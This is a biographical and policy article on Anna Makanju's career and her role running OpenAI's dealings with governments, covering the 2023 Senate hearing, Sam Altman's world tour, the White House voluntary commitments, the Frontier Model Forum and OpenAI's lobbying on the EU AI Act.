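# Anna Makanju as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs

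## Makanju's career and the job she took at OpenAI

Anna Makanju, a lawyer and former US national security official, ran OpenAI's relations with governments from 2021 to 2024. Companies call this work global affairs, and it also includes lobbying and dealing with regulators and international bodies. Few politicians had heard of OpenAI when she took the job. The release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 made the company famous, and legislators in many countries wanted to know what it was building. In August 2024, Chris Lehane, a political strategist, replaced her as head of OpenAI's policy work. She stayed on in another role and later took a post at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

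In the months after ChatGPT came out, Makanju was the main link between OpenAI and the people who might regulate it. The journalist Issie Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, describes her as largely responsible for an "educational road show and charm offensive" aimed at policymakers. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate in May 2023, Makanju sat behind him. A former Obama administration official told Lapowsky that Makanju was trying to get OpenAI a hearing and a reputation as a constructive player. In Cédric Gouverneur's profile *Anna Adeola Makanju* (2024), Michael McFaul, another Obama aide, calls her the de facto foreign minister of one of the world's largest companies. Both men come from her own political circle, and the profile appeared on August 12, the same month she lost the job. Still, the comparison is fair, because she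 had more or less trained for diplomacy.

### From The Hague to Facebook

Makanju was born in Leningrad to a Ukrainian mother and a Nigerian father, spent her childhood in several countries, and came to Texas as a teenager. She studied linguistics and French at Western Washington University, then law at Stanford, graduating in 2004. According to Stanford Law School's alumni profile, *Anna Makanju*, she meant to practice American criminal law until coursework on genocide changed her mind. It seemed to her then that countries were agreeing that even national leaders must answer for their crimes, and she wanted "to be part of building that system."

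She worked at the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars. Back in the United States, she clerked for Theodore McKee, a federal appeals judge, and then joined the international arbitration group of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju*. Arbitrators settle disputes privately, often between parties in different countries. Apart from the clerkship, all of these jobs were in areas of law that no single government enforces, where rulings have little effect unless states cooperate. This was useful preparation for AI policy, where companies and governments relied on promises and had hardly any binding rules for most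 of her time at OpenAI.

She left the firm to work for five months as a field organizer for Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. She joined his administration in 2009 and stayed for all eight years. Both biographies list her posts there but not their start dates.

Makanju went first to the Pentagon, where she worked on policy toward the states that had emerged from Yugoslavia, a region she knew from the tribunal. She rose to chief of staff in the part of the defense secretary's office that handled Europe and NATO. A chief of staff at that level spends more time keeping the office running than devising policy. She then became director for Russia at the National Security Council, the White House body that tries to get the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to agree on a position before the president decides. After that, she went to the US mission to the United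 Nations as senior policy adviser to the ambassador.

Her last government post was special adviser on Europe and Eurasia to Vice President Joe Biden. The Stanford profile mentions the Cyprus peace talks and the war in Ukraine. Fintool's *Anna Makanju*, a profile on a financial-data site, puts her portfolio at 51 countries.

Much of this work carried over to OpenAI. An adviser to a vice president works out which meetings are worth having, writes the brief, sits in and follows up. In 2023 Makanju was doing the same for Altman, who toured 17 cities on four continents that spring. She told The New York Times for *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) that he tried to "say yes to as many of these kinds of meetings as possible." The National Security Council's daily work of coordinating agencies with different aims also has a corporate counterpart, since a company's lawyers,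 researchers and salespeople rarely want the same thing from a law.

Her earlier career did not prepare her for every part of the job. Her degrees were in languages and law, so she depended on colleagues for the technical side of AI. Her government posts were all in the executive branch, not in Congress or a state legislature, and dealt mostly with foreign countries.

When the administration changed in 2017, Makanju looked for another field where she could have some effect and chose technology. She went first to SpaceX, the rocket company, where she worked on widening global access to Starlink, its satellite internet service, which had no customers yet. A satellite operator needs each country's permission to use radio frequencies and sell connections there, so expansion depends on dozens of national regulators, each with its own rules and telephone companies to protect. The Aspen Security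 Forum's *Anna Makanju* classifies the job as technology regulation.

In 2018 she moved to Facebook, now Meta. The fellowship biography lists two posts there, public policy manager for global elections and global policy manager for content regulation. Facebook was then under heavy criticism for letting Russian operatives use its platform during the 2016 US election, which would explain why it wanted a former White House director for Russia. Content regulation is a separate problem that covers what a platform must take down, who decides, and what happens if the platform refuses. Makanju was still at Facebook in December 2020, when the cosmetics company Coty appointed her to its board.

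Facebook was probably the most direct preparation for OpenAI. She represented the company to angry governments at a time when rules were arriving years after the product. "We don't want this to be like previous technological revolutions," she told The New York Times in 2023, and OpenAI said at the time that it hoped to learn from the industry's earlier mistakes. The two jobs also shared subject matter. In April 2024, at a conference covered in Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s Makanju is bullish on government using her company’s tech*, she named deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, as one of OpenAI's major concerns because they could spread disinformation.

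### OpenAI in 2021

The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports that Makanju joined OpenAI in September 2021, and the Stanford profile's timeline gives the same year. This was more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large models require. Fortune's *Sam Altman* calls the early organization "a once obscure nonprofit research lab," which is about right for the general public, though researchers knew it well. In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, its most powerful language model at the time. Soon afterward it began selling access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model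 and get text back. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, according to its year-end update (OpenAI, 2020), and the buyers were mostly software developers.

The same update announced that Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start what became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. One of Anthropic's co-founders, Jack Clark, had been OpenAI's policy director, according to *Jack Clark*, his biography at CSET, a Georgetown University research center. So OpenAI had lost its head of policy not long before Makanju arrived, although it is not clear that she formally succeeded him.

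Until then, OpenAI's policy work had been more research than lobbying. Miles Brundage joined the policy team as a research scientist in 2018 and became head of policy research, a move the profile site me.sh dates to January 2021. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he recalls that his teams started the external red teaming program, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave before its release. He writes that they also led the work on the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results, and published on the social effects of language models, on regulation, and on governing AI through the supply of computing hardware. Most of this work was meant to advise the company or persuade other researchers.

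In 2021, when OpenAI released DALL-E, a system that makes images from written descriptions, it sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show the technology to lawmakers. Altman had written as early as 2015 that governments should regulate the most powerful AI, and Makanju told The New York Times that he had long thought it better to talk to regulators early. But a demonstration by a scientist could not replace the work of staff who follow a bill from draft to vote. The European Commission had proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and a company selling a general-purpose model had good reason to care how the final text would define such models.

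### What a global affairs office does

The Obama Foundation's 2023 speaker biography, *Anna Makanju*, describes her as leading OpenAI's "policy and engagement strategy." Policy here means deciding the company's position. Staff read a draft law, ask engineers what compliance would involve, and negotiate a position with the legal, research and product teams, some of whom will dislike the result. Engagement means taking that position to people with power over the outcome, through private meetings, written comments, testimony and public statements. Companies also get information through these contacts. One that talks to a regulator every month usually learns what the regulator wants well before a rule appears, in time to change its product or its argument.

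At an AI company in 2023, the job also involved a good deal of teaching, because many of the officials had never used a language model. Teaching is hard to separate from lobbying when the teacher has money at stake. Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from industry for that reason, and that his own analysis had surely carried some bias despite his efforts. The same caution applies more strongly to a global affairs office, whose job is to represent the company's interests, than to the research group he ran.

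Makanju's team was small. The New York Times counted five policy experts under her in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. By that autumn, her senior staff included James Hairston, head of international policy, who had also come from Meta after a decade there, according to his speaker biography in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 High-Level Track*. With so few staff, Altman did much of the persuading himself, and in June he was meeting heads of government in person.

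The team's later growth suggests how many separate jobs Makanju's group had been doing at once. By 2025 OpenAI had a head of policy operations, Morgan Dwyer, who developed and coordinated the company's policy positions, according to SERC's *Morgan Dwyer Biography* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the global affairs team made three key hires for American state policy alone, including one who covers just the Northeast. Those three hires amount to more than half the number of experts Makanju had for the whole world in mid-2023.

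OpenAI took the phrase "global affairs" from much larger companies. Kent Walker was president of global affairs at Google, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, had the same title at Meta. In July 2023 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of frontier models, then the most capable general-purpose models. In the launch statement, which Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* reproduces, Walker spoke for Google, president Brad Smith for Microsoft, and Makanju for OpenAI. Makanju was a vice president with a handful of staff, while her counterparts ran departments many times larger.

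### Her titles at OpenAI

Makanju held three titles at the company, and only the first has a firm starting date.

- Head of public policy, from September 2021. The New York Times still used this title on June 7, 2023.
- Vice president of global affairs, from June or July 2023. The earliest dated use is from July 21, 2023.
- Vice president of global impact, from some point after April 2024.

The July date comes from OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, a post in which Makanju, as "VP of Global Affairs," welcomed voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had made to the White House and that no law enforces. AllSides' *Tech Giants Make ‘Voluntary’ Pledge To Develop Responsible AI* (2023) reports that the White House announced them on Friday, July 21. If The New York Times had her title right six weeks earlier, she was promoted between then and the post, and she was still head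 of public policy during the Senate hearing and most of Altman's travels, the best-known part of the job.

Makanju was probably the first person at OpenAI to hold the global affairs title, though no source, including OpenAI and her biographers, confirms it. Clark had been policy director, Makanju joined with a different title, and the global affairs title appears only once the company was dealing with governments on several continents.

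It is even less clear when Makanju took her third title, "global impact." She was vice president of global affairs when she spoke at Semafor's conference on April 18, 2024, and an undated Stanford profile lists "global impact" as the more recent role. The change probably came when Lehane took over the policy work that August, but OpenAI has not published a date. Some biographies kept the old title. Sinead Bovell (2025), in the podcast *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think*, introduced Makanju as vice president of global affairs on October 30, 2025, more than a year after Lehane took over. Her title in sources from after August 2024 is therefore not a reliable indication of who was running OpenAI's lobbying.

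## How her office reached governments

In June 2022, nine months after Makanju joined OpenAI, three of its employees went to Brussels for the company's first meeting with European Commission officials. According to the Commission's record, quoted in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), they wanted officials to clarify how the draft AI Act would sort systems by risk, and asked how they could help. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees had seemed afraid of overregulation, and added, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." In September the company sent a seven-page white paper with its views on the draft.

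With American lawmakers, OpenAI relied more on demonstrations, such as Sutskever's showing of DALL-E in 2021. These suited an audience that would never read a technical paper. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI received meeting requests faster than it could answer them. *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation* (Computing, 2024) relays a Financial Times interview with David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, who said the company had three people on public policy when ChatGPT had 100 million users. Senior people would ask for a conversation, he said, and "there was nobody who could pick up the phone."

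### Altman in Washington

With so few staff, OpenAI had its chief executive, Sam Altman, meet lawmakers himself. In January 2023 he attended an off-the-record Aspen Institute breakfast for members of Congress, where he answered questions and previewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. That month, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, visited OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Altman told him that AI could have a devastating effect on labor and cut the workweek from five days to one.

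Altman returned to Washington in early May. He went to the White House with the chief executives of Microsoft, Google and Anthropic to meet Vice President Kamala Harris, and discussed regulation and China with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Brad Smith of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, told The New York Times that the two companies had coordinated their messages before the White House visit, and that he and Altman commented on drafts of each other's memos and blog posts. By early June, Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress.

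The largest of these events was a dinner at the Capitol on Monday, May 15, which Lieu hosted with Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican. Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 House members from both parties and took questions for two and a half hours. He asked ChatGPT to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson introducing the bill, and Lieu found the results convincing.

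The task was a clever choice because every member of Congress knows what a post office bill looks like and could judge the result immediately. But it was also a very easy and harmless test, and it showed the guests little of how the model fails. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who called the dinner "a magic show" for the regulators. She objected especially to its timing, the night before a hearing on how to regulate the company. The guests were House members and the hearing was in the Senate, so the senators who questioned Altman the next morning had not attended the dinner. Her complaint about the company teaching its own regulators still applies.

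On March 31, OpenAI staff showed Commission officials in Brussels ChatGPT's safety features and told them the company could instruct it to refuse, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. As Perrigo points out, researchers had already shown that the right prompts could get around such refusals.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The hearing took place on Tuesday, May 16, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Altman testified with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a former New York University professor and critic of AI hype. Makanju sat behind Altman, where a witness's advisers usually sit. It is unclear how much of his testimony she drafted, but he had been rehearsing its themes with lawmakers since January.

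The chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, was used to witnesses who recited talking points and said that Altman was "having a conversation." Cory Booker of New Jersey kept calling Altman "Sam" while using the other witnesses' last names. John Kennedy of Louisiana lost patience with a nuanced answer from Montgomery, then brightened when Altman gave him a short list of proposals, including a federal agency to license powerful models. Kennedy asked whether Altman might like to run the agency. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to suggest candidates.

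Altman also agreed with the senators that AI could deceive people on a large scale, and said it might "entirely automate away some jobs." This was milder than what he had told Lieu in private two months before. Several senators regretted that Congress had given internet platforms broad protection from lawsuits in the 1990s, and Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he did not want to repeat the mistake. Altman assured them that OpenAI was a different kind of company because it did not depend on advertising or design its systems to keep people using them.

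After the three-hour hearing, Altman briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on security risks, then spoke at a steakhouse dinner that Mark Warner of Virginia held for more than a dozen senators. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was among the few who held back praise. He thought it was nice of Altman to testify, but did not want to be "too laudatory of his company just yet."

### The world tour

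Published counts of the stops on Sam Altman's 2023 tour differ. In April, ETCentric's *OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* listed 17 cities, from Toronto to Melbourne, and The New York Times still used that number in June. Business Insider's *Sam Altman is AI's compelling preacher* (2023) counted 16 countries over three months. OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations*, posted on June 29, 2023, gives 25 cities in 22 countries over four weeks in May and June. OpenAI's figures are probably the best, since it ran the trip and counted at the end.

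Altman had already met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in April and promised to cooperate on privacy and data protection. The Verge reported that by May 24 he had also met President Emmanuel Macron of France and the prime ministers of Poland and Spain, Mateusz Morawiecki and Pedro Sánchez. That day he spoke at University College London, where a few protesters outside held signs against building AGI. Fortune (2023) reported that admirers mobbed him afterward, before he left to meet the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He also met Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In June he met Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, and went on to Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. He was in New Delhi on June 7, where he met Narendra Modi, and in Seoul on June 9, where he met President Yoon Suk Yeol. He acknowledged to an audience in Seoul that he was on a "diplomatic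 mission."

His message to his hosts was partly a sales pitch. Business Insider summarized it as saying that AI would benefit countries that worked with it and was coming anyway. In New Delhi he urged governments to support AI research that could improve services such as health care, and said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea," as Phartiyal (2023) reported. He also called for global regulation at many stops.

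According to OpenAI, the leaders everywhere broadly wanted to get the benefits of AI for their citizens and limit its risks. They asked for regular contact with the leading laboratories and safety commitments from them, and were open to a global framework for more powerful future systems. People often asked what OpenAI did with customers' data. The company said it did not train its models on data sent through the API, and that ChatGPT users could opt out of having their data used for training.

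This summary is OpenAI's own, and it omits the trip's one public dispute. In London, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. This was an odd thing to say on a goodwill tour, and a policy staff is supposed to prevent such remarks. Altman withdrew it within days.

Best of AI, a site that summarizes AI news, credits Makanju with a central part in Altman's outreach to world leaders, and Lapowsky's description of her "road show" suggests the same. Her role in each stop of the tour is harder to describe, and it is unclear how many of the meetings she arranged herself.

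She returned to the subject in her October 2025 interview with Bovell. They discussed how leaders had reacted to the demonstrations, why governments focused on deepfakes, and the gap between private and public conversations about AGI. Politicians had reason to worry about deepfakes, since they are among the most likely targets and a fake video could appear in the week before an election. Nobody could demonstrate AGI, because it did not exist. Politicians also had little to gain from raising it in public, where it could sound like science fiction, which may explain why the private talks went further. The interview also covered policymakers who do not use AI themselves, the problem that the demonstrations were meant to solve.

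### Going to lawmakers before a scandal

Best of AI describes Makanju's strategy as going to regulators first and encouraging them to regulate, whereas technology companies had usually waited for a crisis. Congress had to threaten subpoenas to bring in the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google, according to The New York Times, and by then lawmakers were angry. Makanju had seen this later stage of dealing with governments while working at Facebook.

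A company that meets officials before any accident can explain its product without having to defend itself. Officials who have not yet formed a view may adopt some of its vocabulary, and the company gets to know the staff it will need to call when something goes wrong.

Timing also helped OpenAI. Fung notes that the Senate hearing came before the company had any high-profile mishaps, so it is hard to tell how much of the warm reception came from the strategy and how much from a clean record. Leaders of other AI companies were meeting officials too. Quartz observed that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met regulators in Brussels that May, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden. Fung also heard familiar Silicon Valley lines in Altman's testimony, such as the claim that technology is a neutral tool and the invitation to regulate it. Meta's executives had also invited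 regulation, but only after the company's scandals.

### From three people to 35

One chief executive could not keep this up, and governments that have seen a demonstration soon want answers about draft laws. The global affairs team grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by June 2024, according to Financial Times figures reported in Computing, and OpenAI planned to have 50 by the end of that year. The team had staff in Belgium, Ireland, France, Britain, India, Singapore, Brazil and the United States, which made it the company's most international unit. In April 2024, ten months after Altman met Modi, *OpenAI makes first India hire* (Phartiyal, 2024) reported that the company's first employee in India was a head of public policy.

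In Washington, OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023. That November it hired Chan Park, a former senior director at Microsoft, to run policy and partnerships for the United States and Canada. *AI Lobby Expands*, which draws on federal disclosure filings, reports that OpenAI increased its outside lobbyists from three in 2023 to 15 in the first half of 2024, including Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator. Its spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in all of 2023 to $800,000 in those six months.

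These sums are small for the industry. Meta spent $7.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, about 22 times OpenAI's $340,000. OpenAI's figures also exclude most of its outreach to governments in 2023. Organizations must file when they discuss specific laws and regulations with decision makers, and showing ChatGPT to 60 House members over dinner probably does not count. The filings also leave out Altman's time, which was worth far more to the company than its lobbying budget that year.

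The new staff changed the character of the office, and some in the industry complained that OpenAI was replacing specialists in AI policy with ordinary technology lobbyists. Makanju told the Financial Times that her team was not there to "quash regulations," because OpenAI's goal was to make AGI benefit everyone rather than to maximize profit. The team's growth is consistent with her account, since a company that wants good rules also needs people who can read drafts in Brussels and New Delhi. But OpenAI was hiring from the same pool as its larger competitors, and in late April 2024 it added Lehane, whom Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) described as a big name in political messaging.

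### What officials thought of her

A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that he saw Makanju as "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety." Honesty matters in this work because officials depend on company representatives for facts they cannot check, and they stop taking calls from people who mislead them. Josh Lawson, who worked with her at both Meta and OpenAI, told Stanford Law School that she "takes the world as it is without losing sight of what it can be."

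Those who praised her on the record were friends or colleagues, and the former official spoke anonymously about someone from his own political world. No Republican or foreign government has publicly given a comparable assessment. The Commission source who complained about the June 2022 meeting was describing OpenAI's staff in general, and Perrigo does not name the three who attended.

### What the outreach produced

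Access is the easiest result to document. In half a year, OpenAI, which had five policy experts, got Altman in front of at least 100 members of Congress, the vice president and more than half a dozen national leaders. The company also gained goodwill, at least in Washington, where Blumenthal called Altman's attitude "so refreshing."

The strongest evidence that OpenAI's outreach affected rules comes from Europe, though the tour had little to do with it. Business Insider cited Perrigo's findings on the AI Act as a sign that Altman's approach was working, but OpenAI had sent its white paper in September 2022, eight months before the tour. In it, OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have classed many of its models as high-risk. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the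 advocacy group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Even so, OpenAI's own contribution is uncertain because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction with far more staff, and the final law did cover OpenAI's most advanced models. If OpenAI did change the text, it did so through staff meetings and a written argument.

In the United States, the closest thing to a result was the set of voluntary commitments the White House announced in July 2023. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that leaders it met on Altman's tour wanted safety commitments from the big laboratories. The meetings with Harris and others probably made the agreement easier to reach, but six other companies made the same commitments without a similar tour.

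Altman next testified in Congress in May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. He still had the goodwill that the earlier proposals had earned there. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, describes the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. But Altman no longer asked for a licensing agency. He warned them against ill-considered rules that would slow American companies down in the race with China.

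## What she asked governments to do, and what OpenAI lobbied for

The licensing agency was Altman's idea, and Makanju did not repeat it when she set out her views on regulation at length in January 2024, in an interview at Davos for Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast. The interviewer assumed she had an elevator pitch on guardrails. She replied that many people assumed so, but that OpenAI was very confident only that it wanted "a global regime that includes every country" to deal with catastrophic risk.

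### Makanju's own positions

Her public case for regulation started from the benefits of AI. On July 26, 2023, she said that achieving AI's potential to benefit society "requires oversight and governance." At Davos she said it was unfortunate that people spent so much time on catastrophes. Pressed for an example, she offered "can a rogue system go off and set off nuclear weapons?" She agreed with the interviewer that the discussion had been "fairly theoretical" so far, and said OpenAI had a preparedness team trying to define the risks more specifically.

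For the ordinary uses of AI, she preferred regulation by existing agencies to one general regime, which would have to anticipate every effect on every sector. She liked President Biden's executive order of October 2023 because it told each federal agency to work out guardrails for its own field. She wanted the rules for developers to bind companies that could afford to build next-generation models, and not to affect small businesses. Such a model cost "tens, if not hundreds, of millions of dollars" in chips, data centers and staff, and she reasoned that a company that could pay for all that could also pay to comply.

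Her model for international cooperation was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and she credited Altman with the comparison. She argued that governments had agreed on inspections during the Cold War because each had its own reasons to fear the technology. She thought China was likely to take part, since it was regulating AI at home and was active in talks at the United Nations. She acknowledged that negotiations were not far along.

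Makanju also used the nuclear comparison to suggest what poorer countries might gain. States that accept nuclear inspections can get help with civilian nuclear technology, and she imagined a similar exchange for AI, in which members that adopted the guardrails might get computing power or models tailored to their needs. This would give a country with no AI industry a reason to join. She did not say who would pay for the chips, which were scarce and expensive.

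Access remained one of her main themes after she left the policy job. In her October 2025 interview with Bovell, she warned that whole countries could be left behind and argued that the benefits of AI "won't happen by default." After moving to global impact, she also told Stanford Law School that "we can't just expect it will all be positive" and that people had to "craft the environment" for that. By then she was describing this as an obligation for AI companies as much as for governments.

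### Altman's licensing proposal

On May 16, 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing regime, which was stricter than anything Makanju described at Davos. Under such a regime, a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain models. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quotes him telling Senator Kennedy that he would create a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." The agency would enforce safety standards and could take a license away. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he also wanted tests before release and thought that the United States should act first, but that only a global system would be effective in the end.

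Altman gave no number for the threshold, and a capability threshold is hard to apply because developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it after training. That is too late for a regulator that wants to license the training itself. Computing power is easier to calculate in advance, and Biden's executive order used it to decide which training runs companies had to report. But it only roughly predicts what the finished model can do.

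Six days after the hearing, OpenAI extended the idea to other countries. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the company called for an international authority, similar to the IAEA, for AI systems above a certain capability. The authority would inspect these systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. OpenAI was asking for a stronger body than the IAEA, which inspects nuclear power and reports on it but leaves national regulators to decide which reactors may run.

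Lapowsky writes that Altman has since backed away from the licensing proposal, and his Senate testimony of May 2025 did not include it. It is unclear when he changed his mind, or whether Makanju had any say in it. By September 2026 OpenAI was again asking for mandatory national rules, but *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposed testing and independent assessment rather than licenses.

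### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

The eight voluntary commitments of July 2023, which OpenAI published in full, were much weaker than a license. The companies promised to have experts test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or copying themselves to other computers. They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and to find ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The remaining promises covered sharing information about risks, research on harms such as bias, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

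Makanju said the commitments added "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. They are specific for a political document, but narrow in scope. Where they refer to particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than any on the market at the time. The document lists GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling that summer, among the models not powerful enough to be covered, so most of the testing and reporting promises did not apply to it. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same issues took effect.

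*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research organization GovAI, points out that the companies also did not say how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A developer could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, OpenAI and other companies partly filled this gap by promising to set out the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Makanju welcomed that agreement too, though no law enforced it either.

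The White House text also committed companies to set up or join a forum for safety standards. OpenAI did so five days later by co-founding the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic and others. According to their joint statement, the Forum would identify good safety practices, support research, build a public library of tests and help companies and governments exchange information. Only developers of frontier models could join. The Forum defined these as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excluded every model its founders had released.

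Confino (2023) suggested that the Forum was "the first true A.I. lobby." Makanju said at Davos that it "is really not about regulation." She said companies talked constantly about safe models and responsible deployment, but "no one knows what that means practically," and governments that spoke to each company separately could not tell what any of them was doing. She said a shared vocabulary would help.

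But she also said the Forum would feed into regulation by helping governments decide where to set their thresholds. In saying so, she conceded much of Confino's point, because a group that supplies a law's definitions and cutoffs influences that law even if it never lobbies for a bill. Makanju seemed aware of the problem. The World Economic Forum's *AI* (2024), an article from that March, quotes her as saying, "I don't think anyone should trust companies to self-regulate." She still thought regulators needed the companies' knowledge.

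### The white paper on the EU AI Act

OpenAI had sought changes to a binding law before Altman asked the Senate for licenses. In June 2023, TIME published OpenAI's September 2022 white paper on the AI Act alongside Perrigo's article. The draft Act put strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight and traceability. Some versions discussed in 2022 might have classed general-purpose models as high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes.

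OpenAI's best argument concerned Article 4c, which the French presidency of the EU Council had drafted. It exempted providers of general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused." OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, since a company that looked would find some and lose its exemption. OpenAI suggested exempting providers that banned high-risk uses, checked for misuse periodically and took reasonable steps against it. That fixes the incentive, but it also means a company could learn that people were using its model to reject job applicants, take some reasonable step and stay outside the high-risk rules.

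Two committees of the European Parliament proposed the clause with the widest reach. It would have added to the high-risk list any system whose text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic," along with systems that make convincing fake audio or video of real people. That description covers most of what a language model writes. OpenAI asked the EU to drop the addition and rely on Article 52, which required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content. Labeling helps against deception, but it is a much lighter duty than the requirements for high-risk systems.

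OpenAI's other requests were more modest. The draft required a new compliance assessment whenever a provider made a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and OpenAI wanted an exception for safety fixes, such as an update to catch new kinds of hate speech. It offered to reverse any fix that caused harm. In a footnote, it admitted that the requirement might not apply to a general-purpose provider. In education and employment, it wanted the high-risk label only for systems with a "material impact" on someone's opportunities. The label would still cover software that chose whom to hire, but not software that drafted a job description for a person to edit.

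The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the clause on human-sounding text and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI." Parliament also created a separate category for "foundation models," powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Their providers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI said it supported this category.

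The text that Perrigo calls final was Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 still put duties on general-purpose models as such. OpenAI says in *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, that it publishes summaries of its training content to meet its obligations under Article 53. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act's treatment of such models as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but questions how well the EU can enforce it.

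OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for the paper, and that in it the company had described how it deployed GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft Act as it then stood. It said the Act had "evolved substantially" since and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why it had argued for lighter duties in Brussels and, eight months later, for licenses in Washington.

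The white paper names no author and Perrigo does not mention Makanju, so her part in it has to be inferred. She had been head of public policy for a year when OpenAI sent it, and the paper fell within her job, so she very likely approved it. OpenAI wrote in the paper that realizing the benefits of AGI "requires oversight and governance of AI beyond industry alone." Makanju's statement for the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, ten months later, has almost the same sentence but stops at "oversight and governance." The missing words would have sounded odd at the launch of an industry body. Companies often reuse such language, so the similarity is only weak evidence that she helped write the paper.

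She praised the Act publicly at Davos, saying it was "a remarkable thing" for so many countries to agree on such a complex law, and encouraging regardless of how it affected OpenAI. She added that the company was still waiting to see the details.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when firms turn the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. A critic could make much of this case against OpenAI from Altman's and Makanju's own statements. Altman asked for licenses when OpenAI was ahead of nearly everyone, and the richest applicants can most easily afford to get one. Makanju said that the companies building the models "know the most about them," so a regulator deciding which models needed a license would probably take its thresholds and tests from the firms it was supposed to control. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller AI company, warned on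 the same podcast that established firms could use regulation to block newcomers. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but regulation can have that effect.

Firms can also capture a law by weakening it, which was the concern of OpenAI's European critics. Leufer summarized the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate." He said OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. On this view, a company gives up nothing by asking for regulation in general, because nobody has drafted the law yet, and it earns goodwill that it can use when a real draft arrives.

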